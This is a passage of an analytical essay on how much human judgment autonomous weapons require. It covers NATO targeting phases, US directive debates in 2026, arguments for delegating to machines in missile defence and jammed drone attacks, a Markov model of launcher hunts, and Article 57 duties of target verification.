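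1. **Goals.** Staff work out what the commander wants to achieve, for example stopping supplies at the river, and how to measure success.
2. **Targets.** They study the bridge, check the intelligence, and confirm that an attack would be lawful and within the rules of engagement. If another bridge offers a similar military advantage with less danger to civilians, they should choose that one.
3. **Capabilities.** They compare the weapons that could bring the bridge down and the harm each might do nearby.
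4. **Assignment.** The commander matches a weapon and a unit to the bridge and passes on any restrictions.
5. **Planning and execution.** The unit chooses the hour, the direction of attack and the munition, taking account of civilian movements. A commander approves the mission, and the unit carries it out while continuing to take precautions.
6. **Assessment.** Staff judge the result and advise on whether to strike again.

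The argument is strongest for a fixed target, such as a bridge that people identified days before the strike. They had more time and better evidence than an operator at a screen would have. The bridge doesn't move, so no track can jump from it to something else. If a missile flies there on its own and matches the bridge to a stored image, it takes over very little of the judgment.

Two dangers remain. A bus may be crossing when the missile arrives, and choosing a quiet hour only makes this less likely. A mistake made early in planning can also go uncorrected until the strike. NOTUS reports that in the first days of the war in Iran, US forces mistakenly hit a girls' school that outdated data reportedly listed as a military facility. More phases give people more chances to catch such an error, but only if somebody checks the old entry against new evidence.

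### The point of no return

Roorda's most useful idea is the "point of no return", the moment after which people can no longer influence the direct violent effects of an attack. It comes when a sniper pulls the trigger, but after launch for a cruise missile that accepts new instructions in flight. For an aircraft programmed to search an area and destroy enemy tanks, it comes when the aircraft sets out, even though the aircraft fires its munitions later.

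This is a problem for a rule that simply reserves weapon release for a person. A person can still do something useful after the cruise missile is released, but the last human decision about the tank hunter, as Roorda describes it, comes well before release. Roorda would focus on whoever lets the attack pass the point of no return. That person needs to know the present situation, how the weapon will behave, what might change before it strikes, how good the intelligence is and what the rules require. If any of this leaves too much doubt, the person should postpone the attack, cancel it or tighten its limits.

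The mobile launcher is a harder case than the bridge. NATO doctrine includes rocket launchers of this kind among possible time-sensitive targets, which call for an immediate response. Planners may have approved launchers as a type without knowing where any of them is. When one is found, staff gather the missing information and someone with the authority approves the engagement, a process called "dynamic targeting". If an operator identifies the launcher and asks for that approval, people still make the main decisions, but faster than they did for the bridge.

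Suppose that a commander sends an autonomous aircraft to search the road for an hour. Its launch is the point of no return. The commander can know how the software performed in tests and how many trucks usually pass, but nobody can know at launch whether the truck it selects forty minutes later will be a launcher. People have controlled what kind of object the aircraft looks for and how often it is likely to be wrong, without judging that particular truck.

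Roorda suggests ways to reduce the uncertainty, such as a smaller area, a shorter mission, better intelligence, a guarded perimeter and target types that do not resemble nearby civilian objects. These might be enough in an empty desert. On the road in the example, the lorries are about the same size as the launcher, so a commander following Roorda's advice would have good reason to have a person identify targets or to leave the aircraft on the ground. The context view can therefore lead to the same answer as the strict view, but only if the commander has enough information to estimate the danger and does so honestly.

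More capable software may make that estimate harder. Roorda points out that commanders may restrict a sophisticated weapon more than a simple one because they cannot predict how it will respond. Roorda also argues that the law requires a lawful result, whether that comes from the weapon's own abilities or from how people use it. Lawyers disagree about whether someone must also verify the individual truck.

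### Whether "appropriate" can mean anything

In 2016 the US mission to the United Nations explained that the standard of "appropriate" judgment was deliberately vague, since the right level of judgment changes with the surroundings in which a weapon operates. The word has no formal or agreed definition, according to Just Security's July 2026 article *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*. Critics object that the standard rules out nothing, because an official can call any level of judgment appropriate.

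Defenders have a good argument for flexibility. The time available, the likely errors and the presence of civilians all vary, and a rule written for the ship's gun would be too permissive for the launcher on the road. They can also point out that the directive does not rely on the word "appropriate" alone. Unless someone waives the review, it rules out a weapon that has not been tested realistically, whose operators lack training, or that cannot keep to its intended area and time. But it does not rule out a weapon just because no person identifies the target or releases the munition.

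The defence is weaker on who checks the officials. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reports that Pentagon officials repeatedly declined to discuss which weapons had gone or would go through the review. DiNapoli's comparison with the "reasonable person" test fails here, because courts give that test meaning by publishing decisions about particular accidents. If the Pentagon's reviewers have ever decided how much judgment is appropriate for a drone that hunts trucks, a legislator or an ally cannot find the decision and test it.

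### The dispute over the categories in 2026

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), signed on 5 June, ordered the department to update the directive within 90 days and to review it every year. It is unclear whether the department has issued the update, which was due in early September. The order started an argument about whether the three categories still describe how forces fight.

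Just Security argues for keeping the categories and clarifying their boundaries. In its best example, a brigade sends a swarm of drones against a particular formation of tanks spotted 20 minutes earlier. The formation is a specific target group, so the swarm counts as semi-autonomous. But by the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered for cover. The directive does not make clear whether the swarm may now search for individual tanks that supposedly belonged to the formation. If it may, software has to determine which tanks the commander meant, and the commander's selection determines less and less of what the swarm does.

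The same article shows why a weapon's abilities do not determine its category. Anduril has marketed its Altius drone as able to carry out a whole mission while an operator supervises, but in a 2023 interview the company's chief executive described an operator making the final decision to engage or abort. Depending on the orders for its use, the drone would be either an operator-supervised autonomous weapon, as in the marketing, or a semi-autonomous weapon, as in the interview.

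In *Defining Autonomy*, written for the Washington think tank CSIS, Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande argue that the decision to strike is moving from the drone to the software that combines sensor reports, assigns targets and directs many drones at once. They would extend the definition of an autonomous weapon system to any agent that can select and engage targets by itself, whether it is inside a munition or runs as command software. At present, a drone might go through review while the software that chose its target does not.

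Their definition would close that gap for command software that acts alone. It would not cover a program that proposes a target and waits for a person to click "accept", because a person still intervenes. Programs like the Army's Prometheus and FIRESTORM could therefore fall outside the definition if operators approved each strike. Bondar and Mande also urge the United States to start experimenting with autonomy now, so they are not proposing the wider definition as a way to slow it down.

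American targeting doctrine may be changing too, though the evidence is second-hand. Sputnik's *媒体：五角大楼允许AI在未来军事目标选择中发挥更大作用* (2026), a Russian state agency's summary of Western reporting on an internal Pentagon document, describes a revision that would let AI initiate actions under human control. If the summary is accurate, people would supervise actions that they now initiate.

### Congress and Anthropic

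The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) describes a draft defence bill that the Senate Armed Services Committee completed in June. The bill would write the existing standard of "appropriate levels of human judgment" into law and add requirements. People would have to be able to supervise a weapon, stop it and take manual control. The weapon would have to record the data and logic behind its choice of targets, and the department would keep a register of failures and near misses.

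These records would help with the secrecy problem, because investigators could see why the software picked a lorry. But the listed requirements do not include a person's approval for each conventional strike. The bill would bar AI altogether from only one decision, whether to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. Its drafters evidently could write a fixed rule when they wanted one, but they chose not to write one for ordinary targets.

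Michael Horowitz, who led the 2023 revision of the directive, told NOTUS that the directive was meant to adapt to new technology. He is not very worried about an update because he trusts the armed forces to want reliable weapons, but he would welcome a law that made people central to decisions about force. Senator Ruben Gallego fears that taking people out of those decisions would make it easier to kill, and so to go to war. In a letter to the department, Gallego (2026) asked what safeguards protect civilians in countries that host American forces. Price reported in *U.S. military forges ahead on autonomous weaponry* (2026) that Congress was still considering safeguards in late October.

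The department is preparing to field uncrewed weapons in larger numbers. It wants a new Autonomous Warfare Command to begin operating by October 2027 (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). If the standard relies on senior officials to examine each new kind of autonomous weapon, they will find it harder to do so carefully as the kinds multiply, and they will be more tempted to use the waiver for urgent need.

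A company can also try to limit how the military uses its technology. In early 2026 the Pentagon adopted a policy that suppliers must accept "any lawful use" of their AI models. Anthropic, which makes the model Claude, refused contract changes that would have removed safeguards against using its models in fully autonomous weapons and for mass surveillance within the United States. In February and March, the Pentagon responded by taking what the Arms Control Association calls unprecedented coercive actions against the company.

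The two sides disagreed about who may set a limit and where it should lie. On the context view, commanders and officials match human judgment to the weapon and the setting, and a supplier's fixed ban takes away some of that choice. Anthropic's ban was closer to the strict view, but it applied to a type of weapon rather than a particular decision. The directive has no "fully autonomous" category, so it is unclear from that phrase alone whether the ban would cover a supervised gun that defends a ship.

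The White House has sided with the department on future contracts. In a June memorandum, it told agencies to ensure that no company can disable an AI system that American forces depend on, or materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval. A supplier could still refuse to sell, but once the system is in service, a limit on what it may decide alone would have to come from the department, the president, Congress or the courts.

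## The case for letting machines identify and release where people are too slow or out of reach

Sometimes nobody can choose where the human decision goes in an engagement. A missile may arrive before a person has made sense of the radar picture, or jamming may cut the radio link between a drone and its operator. Senior reviews, commanders' orders and suppliers' bans all assume that somebody does have that choice. The delegation view holds that a human decision should not be mandatory when nobody does, nor in any case where a machine would decide better than a person. The first argument is about time and the second about accuracy, and either can hold without the other. A machine might be the only thing able to act in six seconds even if it mistakes lorries for launchers more often than people do, and it might be more accurate than an operator who has all afternoon.

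### Arkin and Trsek

Ronald Arkin, an American roboticist, is the best-known defender of delegation. In *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Robots* (2009), he argues that soldiers do wrong partly because they are frightened, angry or tired, whereas a robot does not have to protect itself and can hold fire until the situation is clear. Its software would check each shot against limits that people had drawn from the law of war and the rules of engagement, rather than making its own moral judgments, and would allow lethal force only within those limits. For Arkin, the question is "at what level is the human in the loop?" The people who write the limits are also in the loop, at a different level from whoever pulls the trigger.

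Trsek (2014), in *Cutting the Cord*, turns this into a proposal for aircraft. Trsek, a US Air Force officer who had led formations of F-15 fighters, defines the risk of an attack as the probability of misidentifying the target times the harm that follows. For a given target the harm is the same whoever shoots, so a machine that misidentifies no more often than a person adds no risk. Trsek concedes that one programming error could affect a whole fleet, whereas a pilot's misreading of the rules affects only that pilot's attacks.

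Trsek would begin with interdiction and with air combat beyond visual range, where fighter jets already shoot at aircraft more than 20 or 30 miles away. Interdiction means striking targets behind the front, mostly fixed places that planners have already approved. Trsek thinks machines can tell tanks, missile batteries and fighter jets apart, but does not extend this claim to telling individual combatants from civilians.

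In both jobs, a commander would set the confidence threshold the software must reach before release, and could set a different one for each type of target. The aircraft would compare its sensor data with stored images, expected positions and flight profiles. If the match fell below the threshold, the aircraft would not fire. Responsibility would move up to whoever set the threshold. Trsek accepts that a high threshold would make some missions fail.

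Air combat is a hard case for the strict view. A pilot who fires at 30 miles relies on a target label produced from radar, radio signals and a controller's report, and cannot check it by eye. Trsek calls it absurd to hold that pilot liable for a wrong label. Asaro and Article 36 object to having a person press a button whenever a light comes on, but a fighter pilot at long range may not be doing much more.

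Trsek tests the idea on two disasters. In 1994, American F-15 pilots shot down two American Black Hawk helicopters over northern Iraq, killing all 26 people aboard. The pilots had flown past for a visual check and mistaken the helicopters for Iraqi Hinds. Trsek admits that software might have made the same mistake, because a Black Hawk with external fuel tanks looks like a Hind with weapon pods. But the software might not have reached its threshold for identifying a target, and it would have made the call to the airborne commander that the pilots left out.

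In 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner and killed 290 people. The captain had less than four minutes to decide. Some of the crew reported that the aircraft was descending, while the ship's Aegis combat system recorded a steady climb. Trsek suggests that software without fear or a preconception that the ship was under attack might have weighed the conflicting evidence better, and that an uncrewed aircraft facing the same doubt would not have engaged.

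That last point doesn't apply to ships. An uncrewed aircraft can hold fire because its loss costs only money, but a cruiser that holds fire may lose its crew. A threshold for defending people would therefore have to be lower than one for hunting launchers, and the system would shoot at more airliners by mistake. The threshold also protects people only if the software's confidence scores are accurate. A score of 95 per cent should mean one error in twenty on the roads and in the weather where the weapon is used, not only on the images engineers used for testing.

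### How many seconds a person gets

Suppose a ship's radar detects a missile 20 kilometres away. At 300 metres per second the missile arrives in about 67 seconds, and at 900 in about 22. The crew cannot spend all of that on a decision. The time left for people is

t = (R − d)/v − d/u − s

where R is the detection range, d the closest distance at which the ship can safely destroy the missile, v the missile's speed, u the interceptor's speed, and s the time that the equipment needs. The table assumes that d is 3 kilometres and u is 600 metres per second. It allows five seconds for the radar to confirm a track and three for the launcher to respond. These are round figures for illustration and do not describe any particular ship.

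| Time remaining | Missile at 300 m/s | Missile at 900 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| From detection to impact | 67 s | 22 s |
| After removing the last 3 km | 57 s | 19 s |
| After removing the interceptor's flight | 52 s | 14 s |
| After confirming the track | 47 s | 9 s |
| After the launcher's response | 44 s | 6 s |

In 44 seconds, a trained officer can look at the display, question a colleague and decide. With six seconds for both identification and release, a person can press a button but can hardly learn anything the software has not already put on the screen.

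The gap widens if the crew wants time for a second shot. If it takes two seconds to see that the first has missed, people have about 33 seconds before the first launch against the slower missile. Against the faster one, the first interceptor would have to launch almost four seconds before the radar detected the missile.

Propeller-driven attack drones can overwhelm an operator by number rather than speed. At 50 metres per second, a drone detected at 20 kilometres takes 400 seconds to arrive. That is plenty of time for one operator to deal with one drone, but if twenty come together and the operator takes them in turn, each gets at most 20 seconds, including the time needed to shoot.

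The time argument supports delegation for the fast missile but not for the bridge in Roorda's account of NATO targeting, which staff can study for hours or days. The mobile launcher falls between them, because people have minutes to decide and the outcome depends on how they use them.

### A model of the launcher hunt

*Modeling Cognitive and Tactical Aspects in Hunter-Killer Missions* (Berman, 2006) analyzes a case very like the hunt for the launcher. A person directs an armed drone to several suspected sites and decides at each whether the object there is worth attacking. Berman models this as a Markov chain, a process that moves between states with fixed probabilities that depend only on the present state.

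Time at a site runs in short steps, up to a limit that Berman calls the classification window. At each step the operator decides to fire, decides to move on, or keeps looking. Two numbers govern this. The first, d(t), is the chance that an operator who is still undecided makes up his or her mind at step t. The second, q(t), is the chance that a decision made at that step is correct. If the object is a launcher and the window lasts T steps, the chance that the operator recognises it and fires is

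P = Σ (1 − d(1)) … (1 − d(t − 1)) × d(t) × q(t), summed from t = 1 to T.

The operator's orders determine what happens if the window closes without a decision. The operator holds fire under a "cautious" policy and fires under a "greedy" one. Firing at that point adds (1 − d(1)) … (1 − d(T)) to the chance of attacking a launcher and a similar amount to the chance of attacking a tractor.

In the model, an operator's accuracy rises with the time taken to decide, up to 90 per cent for an expert. Stress can make an operator decide too soon and badly, or hesitate, so that the window for engagement often closes before a decision. Each missile has an 80 per cent chance of destroying what it is aimed at. Berman chose these values to illustrate the model, and proposed field trials to measure real ones.

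In the first scenario, a pickup truck has just launched a rocket and will reach a hiding place in three minutes. It is on one of five routes, among farm vehicles that look similar. The drone carries four missiles.

| Plan | Chance of destroying the launcher |
|---|---|
| Up to 60 seconds per route, four routes | 0.61 |
| No identification, one missile at each of four routes | 0.64 |
| Up to 43 seconds per route, five routes | 0.72 |
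| Up to 27 seconds per route, five routes | 0.66 |
| The same, with a hasty operator | 0.51 |
| Up to 27 seconds per route, four routes, hesitant operator | 0.61 |

An operator who spends a full minute looking has to skip one route, and the launcher may be on it. Spending 27 seconds covers every route but leaves less time to judge correctly, and this plan does worst if pressure makes the operator hasty. The best plan is in between, but the table overstates how well it would work, because its expected length is exactly three minutes, so many missions would overrun, and the model lets the operator keep attacking the launcher after it should have disappeared.

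The second row should worry anyone who plans by such scores. Firing without identifying anything scores higher than spending a careful minute on each route, yet there is only one launcher, so at least three of the four missiles are fired at farm vehicles or whatever else is on the road. Berman points out that identification reduces this damage, but the score doesn't include it, because the model treats a missile fired at a farmer only as a wasted missile.

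Berman also tried a better camera, which raised the expert's ceiling from 90 to 97 per cent. The chance of success with the 27-second window rose only from 0.66 to about 0.70, because the operator was short of time rather than detail. Delegating identification to faster software could help more. If software could judge each route in five seconds and be right 90 per cent of the time, it could check all five routes and still have time for two shots at the launcher. Its chance of success would be roughly 0.9 × 0.96, or 0.86. If it checked all five routes, it would also have about one chance in three of attacking at least one innocent vehicle. Berman did not model a machine that identifies targets, so the gain depends on an accuracy that someone would first have to demonstrate.

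A second scenario gives the operator 45 minutes to attack an air-defence battery in which six of eight suspected vehicles are real launchers. With eight missiles and two minutes per vehicle, an operator who identifies targets first destroys 75 per cent of the launchers, while firing one missile at each vehicle without looking destroys 80 per cent. With twelve missiles and no time limit, identifying first destroys 86 per cent. With only four missiles, firing blind destroys 40 per cent, and identifying first does better. Firing without looking is therefore the better choice when missiles are plentiful and time is short. But Berman concludes that longer windows are generally preferable when missiles and time are both scarce and at least half of the objects are real targets, because stress impairs judgment so much.

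### What fielded systems leave to people

By late 2026, armed forces had delegated more of these decisions to machines in missile defence and in the final stage of drone attacks than in any other area. The quality of the evidence varies considerably.

| System | Who identifies | Who releases | If the link fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close-in ship guns | Software in automatic mode, from speed and course | Software, once the crew has switched it on; the crew can stop it | Seldom matters, because the crew is aboard |
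| Counter-drone turrets | Software finds and tracks | Software works out the aim; who fires is less clear | Depends on the turret |
| Loitering munitions | An operator with a camera, or a seeker that homes on radar signals | An operator launches; the final dive may be automatic | Depends on the model |
| Ukrainian and Russian attack drones | Usually an operator; software in a few reported attacks | An operator, by launching or by marking the target | Some carry on to the target |
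| Uncrewed aircraft with fighters | Unclear | Apparently an operator | US rules allow an attack only on a target already selected |

Guns that defend ships against missiles are the oldest and best-established case. The American Phalanx can search, track, assess and fire by itself once sailors have put it in automatic mode. It reacts to objects that are approaching fast and does not recognise types of missile, so sailors make the important decision when they judge that nothing friendly or civilian will fly into its range.

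The public evidence is weaker for counter-drone guns. *Autonomy and the Future of Australian Air Power* (Visser, 2026) cites a press report on Sky Sentinel, a Ukrainian turret that finds and tracks drones by itself and provides "firing solutions". It has reportedly shot down Shahed attack drones and some cruise missiles. A firing solution is an instruction on where to aim, so it is unclear from the phrase whether a soldier still gives the order to fire.

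Loitering munitions circle over an area and then dive onto a target. Azerbaijan used them against Armenian radars and missile launchers in the 2020 war over Nagorno-Karabakh, as Barrie, Ebert and colleagues (2021) recount in *Armed uninhabited aerial vehicles and the challenges of autonomy*. One of these, the Israeli Harop, carries a camera and can also home on a radar's signals. We can't tell from a list of destroyed launchers whether an operator or the munition's seeker picked each one. Barrie and colleagues reserve the term "autonomous weapon" for a system that can call off an attack if it would harm too many civilians. A munition that dives on any active radar doesn't meet that definition, but it could well count as autonomous under the American directive, which doesn't require that ability.

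The most important recent argument for delegation comes from Ukraine, where both sides jam radio links every day. A small attack drone may lose its video link and its commands just as it nears the target. 24 Канал's *Навіть попри те, що росіяни глушать зв'язок* (2026) cites an analyst from Ukraine's 413th RAID drone regiment, who reports that Ukrainian drones can now finish an attack after jamming has cut off the operator. The analyst's unit uses these drones, but the account gives no success rate. LB.ua's *Спинити розвиток уже неможливо* (2026; "The development can no longer be stopped") explains how guidance that works without the operator may make jamming less effective, and how dummy targets can be used against it.

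Usually, the operator marks a target on the screen and the software tracks it, as guided missiles have long done. A person has identified the target and committed the weapon, but the software may already have influenced that person's choice. One enthusiastic account, quoted by Мартищенко in *«Знайшов – уразив. Уже без оператора»* ("Found it, hit it. Without the operator now"), describes software that detects a target a kilometre away when the operator may not see it at all.

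Some attacks have reportedly gone further. *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* (Castellanos-Jankiewicz, 2026) describes an attack about two years earlier in which ten drones struck a field near Bakhmut and killed at least two soldiers. Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone maker, said that AI identified the targets: "We just launch it and we know everything will be dead". This is a maker's account, and press coverage called the attack a one-time test, so it does not establish normal Ukrainian practice. Castellanos-Jankiewicz, who wants new international rules, also writes that machines of this kind killed three civilians in Zaporizhzhia in July 2026. There is even less public evidence about who or what picks the targets on the Russian side.

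The war in Ukraine gives defenders of delegation a serious argument. If a drone must break off whenever its link fails, a cheap jammer protects a tank as well as armour does. The soldiers whom the tank shells then suffer, as does their country, which has fewer soldiers to lose. UNITED24 Media's *Should Ukraine Have to Justify Its Use of Battlefield AI?* asks how a country at war should balance survival, autonomy and ethics. The argument is strong when a drone completes an attack on a tank its operator has marked, but weaker when the drone searches for its own target, because the jammer has then prevented any person from identifying that target.

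Uncrewed aircraft that fly with fighters are still in testing, although the US Air Force has ordered two types into production. In July, Stassis (2026) reported in *Air Force completes first-ever CCA live-fire test with Anduril YFQ-44A* that Anduril's YFQ-44A had fired the first live missile from an American aircraft of this class. In October, Trevithick (2026) reported in *F-22 Pilot Controls FQ-44 Fighter Drone From The Cockpit* that a fighter pilot had controlled one of these aircraft from the cockpit for the first time. General Atomics' YFQ-42A fired its first missile in November. *YFQ-42A Vengeance Fires Its First Missile* (Rogoway, 2026) quotes the Air Force on earlier flights, which checked the data link and whether "operator commands were executed precisely".

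This suggests that a person orders the shot. We learn little about identification from it, because the YFQ-42A fired at a digital target in empty airspace (Stassis, 2026, *YFQ-42A Vengeance becomes first CCA to fire air-to-air munition*), with no airliner or friendly aircraft it could have mistaken for the target. The Air Force wants at least 500 of these first aircraft by 2032, so the question will soon matter in practice.

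### Objections to delegation

Missile defence is the best example for the delegation view, but it is unrepresentative. An object flying at a warship at 900 metres per second can be identified almost by its speed alone, because no airliner flies nearly so fast. The missile at 300 metres per second is easier to confuse with an airliner, but it also leaves the crew 44 seconds. In this example, then, people have the least time when they are least needed. This pattern does not hold on land, where a launcher drives at the same speed and on the same roads as a lorry, so its movement does almost nothing to identify it. The stakes also differ. If a ship's crew hesitates, the ship may sink, whereas a drone operator who hesitates usually loses a target. That loss can still be grave if the launcher fires on a town an hour later.

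Deadlines are also not always fixed. The ship's six seconds follow from detecting the missile at 20 kilometres. If an aircraft overhead detected it at 100, the same calculation would leave the crew about a minute and a half. Berman's three minutes depend on a choice too. Analysts in that scenario have already narrowed the hiding places down to three, so a commander could watch them all and attack when the truck comes out. More drones or operators would also allow more time to examine each route. A commander may reasonably reject these options because they cost money and sometimes let the launcher fire again, but should then acknowledge having judged speed to be worth the extra errors.

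Competition makes that judgment harder to reverse. In *Russia‑Ukraine war is accelerating the dangerous race toward fully autonomous drones*, McAuliffe (2026) fears that battlefield incentives will "completely push aside human targeting". If one side shortens its engagements, the other has less time to respond, and both can then truthfully say that people are too slow.

A drone that loses its link can call off the attack and turn back, circle until the signal returns or come down on empty ground. An aircraft that loses contact with headquarters may also still have a human aboard or nearby. In one of Visser's hypothetical cases, two F-35s lose communications on the way to a strike, and the pilots judge the threat and the danger to bystanders themselves before deciding whether to go on. In another, uncrewed Ghost Bats fly beside a crewed fighter and adjust their own formation, while the fighter's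 commander keeps authority over lethal force. An enemy can still jam a link of a few miles, but it is harder to jam than one that crosses a continent. Keeping the decision with a crew in the air suits expensive aircraft better than a cheap drone whose operator sits in a trench.

When a drone has to finish an attack alone, the risk of hitting the wrong target depends largely on how early the link fails. At 30 metres per second, a drone that loses its operator one kilometre from the target flies unsupervised for 33 seconds. If the link fails ten kilometres out, the gap is more than five minutes, long enough for the marked truck to pass several junctions and for the software to switch to a different truck. A commander who allows such attacks could therefore limit the time between the operator's last look and the impact, setting a shorter limit on a busy road than over empty ground.

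## What the law of armed conflict requires of people before and during an attack

A commander may limit the time between an operator's last look and the impact out of caution or because the law requires it. The main rule is Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. Article 57 sets out the precautions attackers must take to spare civilians. Its negotiators had human planners, pilots and gunners in mind, and it doesn't mention software or tracks.

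### The duties in Article 57

| Duty | Provision | In the hunt for the launcher |
|---|---|---|
| Do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective and that the Protocol allows an attack on it | 57(2)(a)(i) | Find out whether this truck is the launcher |
| Choose weapons and tactics that avoid or minimise harm to civilians | 57(2)(a)(ii) | Use a smaller warhead, or wait until the truck leaves the village |
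| Refrain from an attack expected to cause civilian harm that is excessive compared with the military advantage | 57(2)(a)(iii) | Weigh the launcher against the families at the fuel station |
| Cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or the harm would be excessive | 57(2)(b) | Turn the weapon away when the truck proves to be a lorry |
| Where several targets offer a similar advantage, choose the one that endangers civilians least | 57(3) | Of two launchers, attack the one parked away from houses |

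The first three duties fall on "those who plan or decide upon an attack". *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Sari, 2026) reports that Switzerland and Austria argued at the treaty conference that only senior commanders could realistically carry such duties, but that most states now read the phrase more widely. The British manual extends responsibility from commanders-in-chief down to "single soldiers opening fire on their own initiative". The test is whether a person has any discretion over how to carry out the attack. An operator choosing between trucks has discretion, and so does the commander who sent the aircraft, so both can owe the duties at once.

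Article 57 does not specify who must cancel or suspend an attack, so in practice the duty falls on anyone who can stop it. According to a 1973 commentary on the draft treaty, those who launch an attack needed their own rule because the planners' observations might be partly wrong or the situation might have changed since. This duty is the closest Article 57 comes to requiring a person at weapon release. But it applies only when a problem "becomes apparent", and an operator who has no picture of the target will notice few problems.

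Attackers must do everything feasible to verify their targets, meaning whatever is practicable in the circumstances, considering both humanitarian and military factors. The ICRC had proposed that attackers "shall ensure" that they had identified their targets properly, but the conference rejected this as unrealistic. Because the duty concerns effort rather than results, hitting a lorry instead of the launcher does not by itself prove a breach, while attackers who checked nothing have broken the rule even if they happened to hit the launcher.

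States disagree about how sure an attacker must be that a target is lawful. Norway requires that it be more likely lawful than not, while France and Spain require "reasonable certainty". Britain gives the target the benefit of the doubt only if the doubt is substantial, and the United States requires a good-faith belief that goes beyond speculation. An operator who is 60 per cent sure that a truck is the launcher could fire under the Norwegian test but probably not under the French one. Sari thinks a single fixed threshold is a mistake, because the certainty required should depend on the military advantage at stake and the danger of being wrong.

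### States outside the treaty

The United States, Israel, India and Türkiye have not joined Additional Protocol I. They are still bound by customary law, the rules that states generally follow and accept as legal obligations. A 2005 ICRC study lists target verification and the other duties in the table as customary rules.

The study is influential but not binding, and a state outside the treaty can dispute how far customary law extends. Türkiye preserved its ability to do so in September 2026, when government experts were finishing a text on autonomous weapons. According to a United Nations transcript, its delegate accepted several paragraphs containing the word "must" but said that accepting them did not mean recognising them as settled customary law.

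Being outside the treaty may make little difference to what soldiers are told to do about verification. As Sari notes, the US Department of Defense's law of war manual requires attackers to confirm that the person or object they are about to attack is the intended target. The first precaution it lists is to review how accurate and reliable the supporting information is.

### Four parts of verification

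Sari, who teaches international law at Exeter, divides verification into four activities. Suppose that intelligence reports a launcher on the road:

1. **Information gathering.** The attackers collect images, radar reports and other evidence about the truck and its surroundings.
2. **Reliability assessment.** They judge how good the evidence is, for example whether the image is sharp enough and whether the report is an hour old.
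3. **Legal characterisation.** They decide whether an object of this kind, used in this way, is a military objective that the law allows them to attack.
4. **Individuation.** They confirm that the truck they are about to hit is the one that all this evidence and judgment concerned.

Article 57 states only the legal characterisation outright. Sari derives the other three from the meaning of "verify", the drafting history and the practice of armed forces.

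Individuation matters most to Sari's argument because it ties the duty to an actual object. In Sari's example, an attacker who knows that mobile rocket launchers are military objectives still doesn't know whether the object on the sensor is a launcher or a lorry. Courts have also looked at individual targets. When the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia tried Pavle Strugar over the shelling of Dubrovnik's Old Town, it did not accept as a defence a bare assertion that enemy forces might have been inside the walls. In Dragomir Milošević's case, the tribunal's appeal judges refused to infer that attacks were lawful from the character of the zones where they took place.

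The duty also continues until the attack. Danish and Norwegian manuals warn that putting a target on an approved list does not fulfil the duty. Under the Norwegian manual, forces that lose sight of a person they intend to attack must identify that person again.

The law therefore covers tracking. In a fast-moving strike, Sari writes, tracking keeps the individuation valid between identification and attack. After a track swap at the junction, the weapon is heading for a lorry that nobody has verified. Article 57 requires planners to do what is feasible to prevent or catch such a swap, which could mean a second look after the junction, but it doesn't require a person to approve each track association.

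### Two weapons, two divisions of labour

Sari applies the four parts to two configurations based on real Israeli weapons. The Harpy flies to a set area, circles and listens for radar signals. It compares each signal with a stored library of enemy air-defence radars and dives on a radar that matches, but breaks off if that radar stops transmitting.

The SPICE-250 is a guided munition that recognises targets through a camera, using software trained on images of each target type. Normally an operator chooses the type and assigns a target to each weapon. The munition's maker has said that whether it may attack a different target when it can't find the assigned one depends on the user's policy and rules of engagement. Sari imagines a wider use, in which the weapon searches an area for air-defence vehicles and self-propelled guns whose positions are unknown, ranks the ones it finds, and then attacks.

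| Part of verification | Harpy | SPICE-250 searching an area |
|---|---|---|
| Information gathering | People study the area beforehand; the weapon detects radar signals | People study the area beforehand; the weapon searches by camera |
| Reliability assessment | People set the certainty required; the weapon tests each signal against its library | People set the certainty required; the weapon tests each object against learned features |
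| Legal characterisation | People, before launch | People, before launch |
| Individuation | The weapon | The weapon, which must also keep hold of the chosen object until it strikes |

People make the legal characterisation in both cases, but individuation is harder for the SPICE-250 than for the Harpy. An enemy air-defence radar is a target because of what it does, and the Harpy detects it doing that. The SPICE-250's camera detects only shapes and other features that usually go with a military vehicle, so its individuation is only as reliable as that connection. A lorry carrying a long tube, for example, could share many of a launcher's features.

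The SPICE-250 also has to follow its chosen vehicle for a time before it strikes, and could switch to another vehicle during that time. Sari sees no such interval with the Harpy because it attacks as soon as the target is confirmed. But the Harpy's dive still takes time, and a matching signal does not show who is standing beside the radar.

Sari also warns that if a weapon's software learns and adjusts its own target profiles or the certainty it requires, it begins to change the legal characterisation that people made before launch. A commander would then be relying on a description of the target that no person had approved.

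### Why Sari and the Red Cross disagree about timing

Sari's main conclusion concerns the moment when someone switches on a weapon that chooses its own targets:

1. The duty of target verification applies to the specific object that will be attacked.
2. When the weapon is activated, no specific object has yet been chosen.
3. Nobody can therefore complete the duty at activation. The weapon has to do the rest, or return control to a person who can.

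The ICRC reaches nearly the opposite conclusion in its 2026 paper *Autonomous Weapons Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, which Sari discusses at length:

1. The rules on attacks presuppose human judgment in context, so decisions about lawfulness "cannot be delegated to machine processes".
2. An autonomous weapon selects and engages targets without human intervention after activation.
3. People must therefore make the legal assessments before activation, for every strike the weapon might carry out, over its whole area and running time.

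The ICRC accepts that machines can do technical tasks, but whoever activates the weapon must ensure that anything it attacks will be a military objective at the moment of the strike, allowing for foreseeable changes. Without limits on the weapon's use, this assessment would be too broad for anyone to make honestly, so the ICRC wants to restrict the types of target such weapons attack, and where, for how long and in what situations forces use them.

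Sari objects that technical tasks can't be separated from legal ones. A weapon that checks whether a signal matches a stored profile to a set level of confidence is gathering information and assessing its reliability, both of which are part of the legal duty. Sari also objects that the ICRC's position would make every use of an autonomous weapon unlawful, because people would have to make every legal assessment themselves, and part of the assessment has to wait until the weapon has chosen an object. Some scholars, including Eliav Lieblich and Eyal Benvenisti, accept that result. The ICRC does not, since it wants to ban only autonomous weapons that target people and those whose effects users cannot adequately understand, predict and explain.

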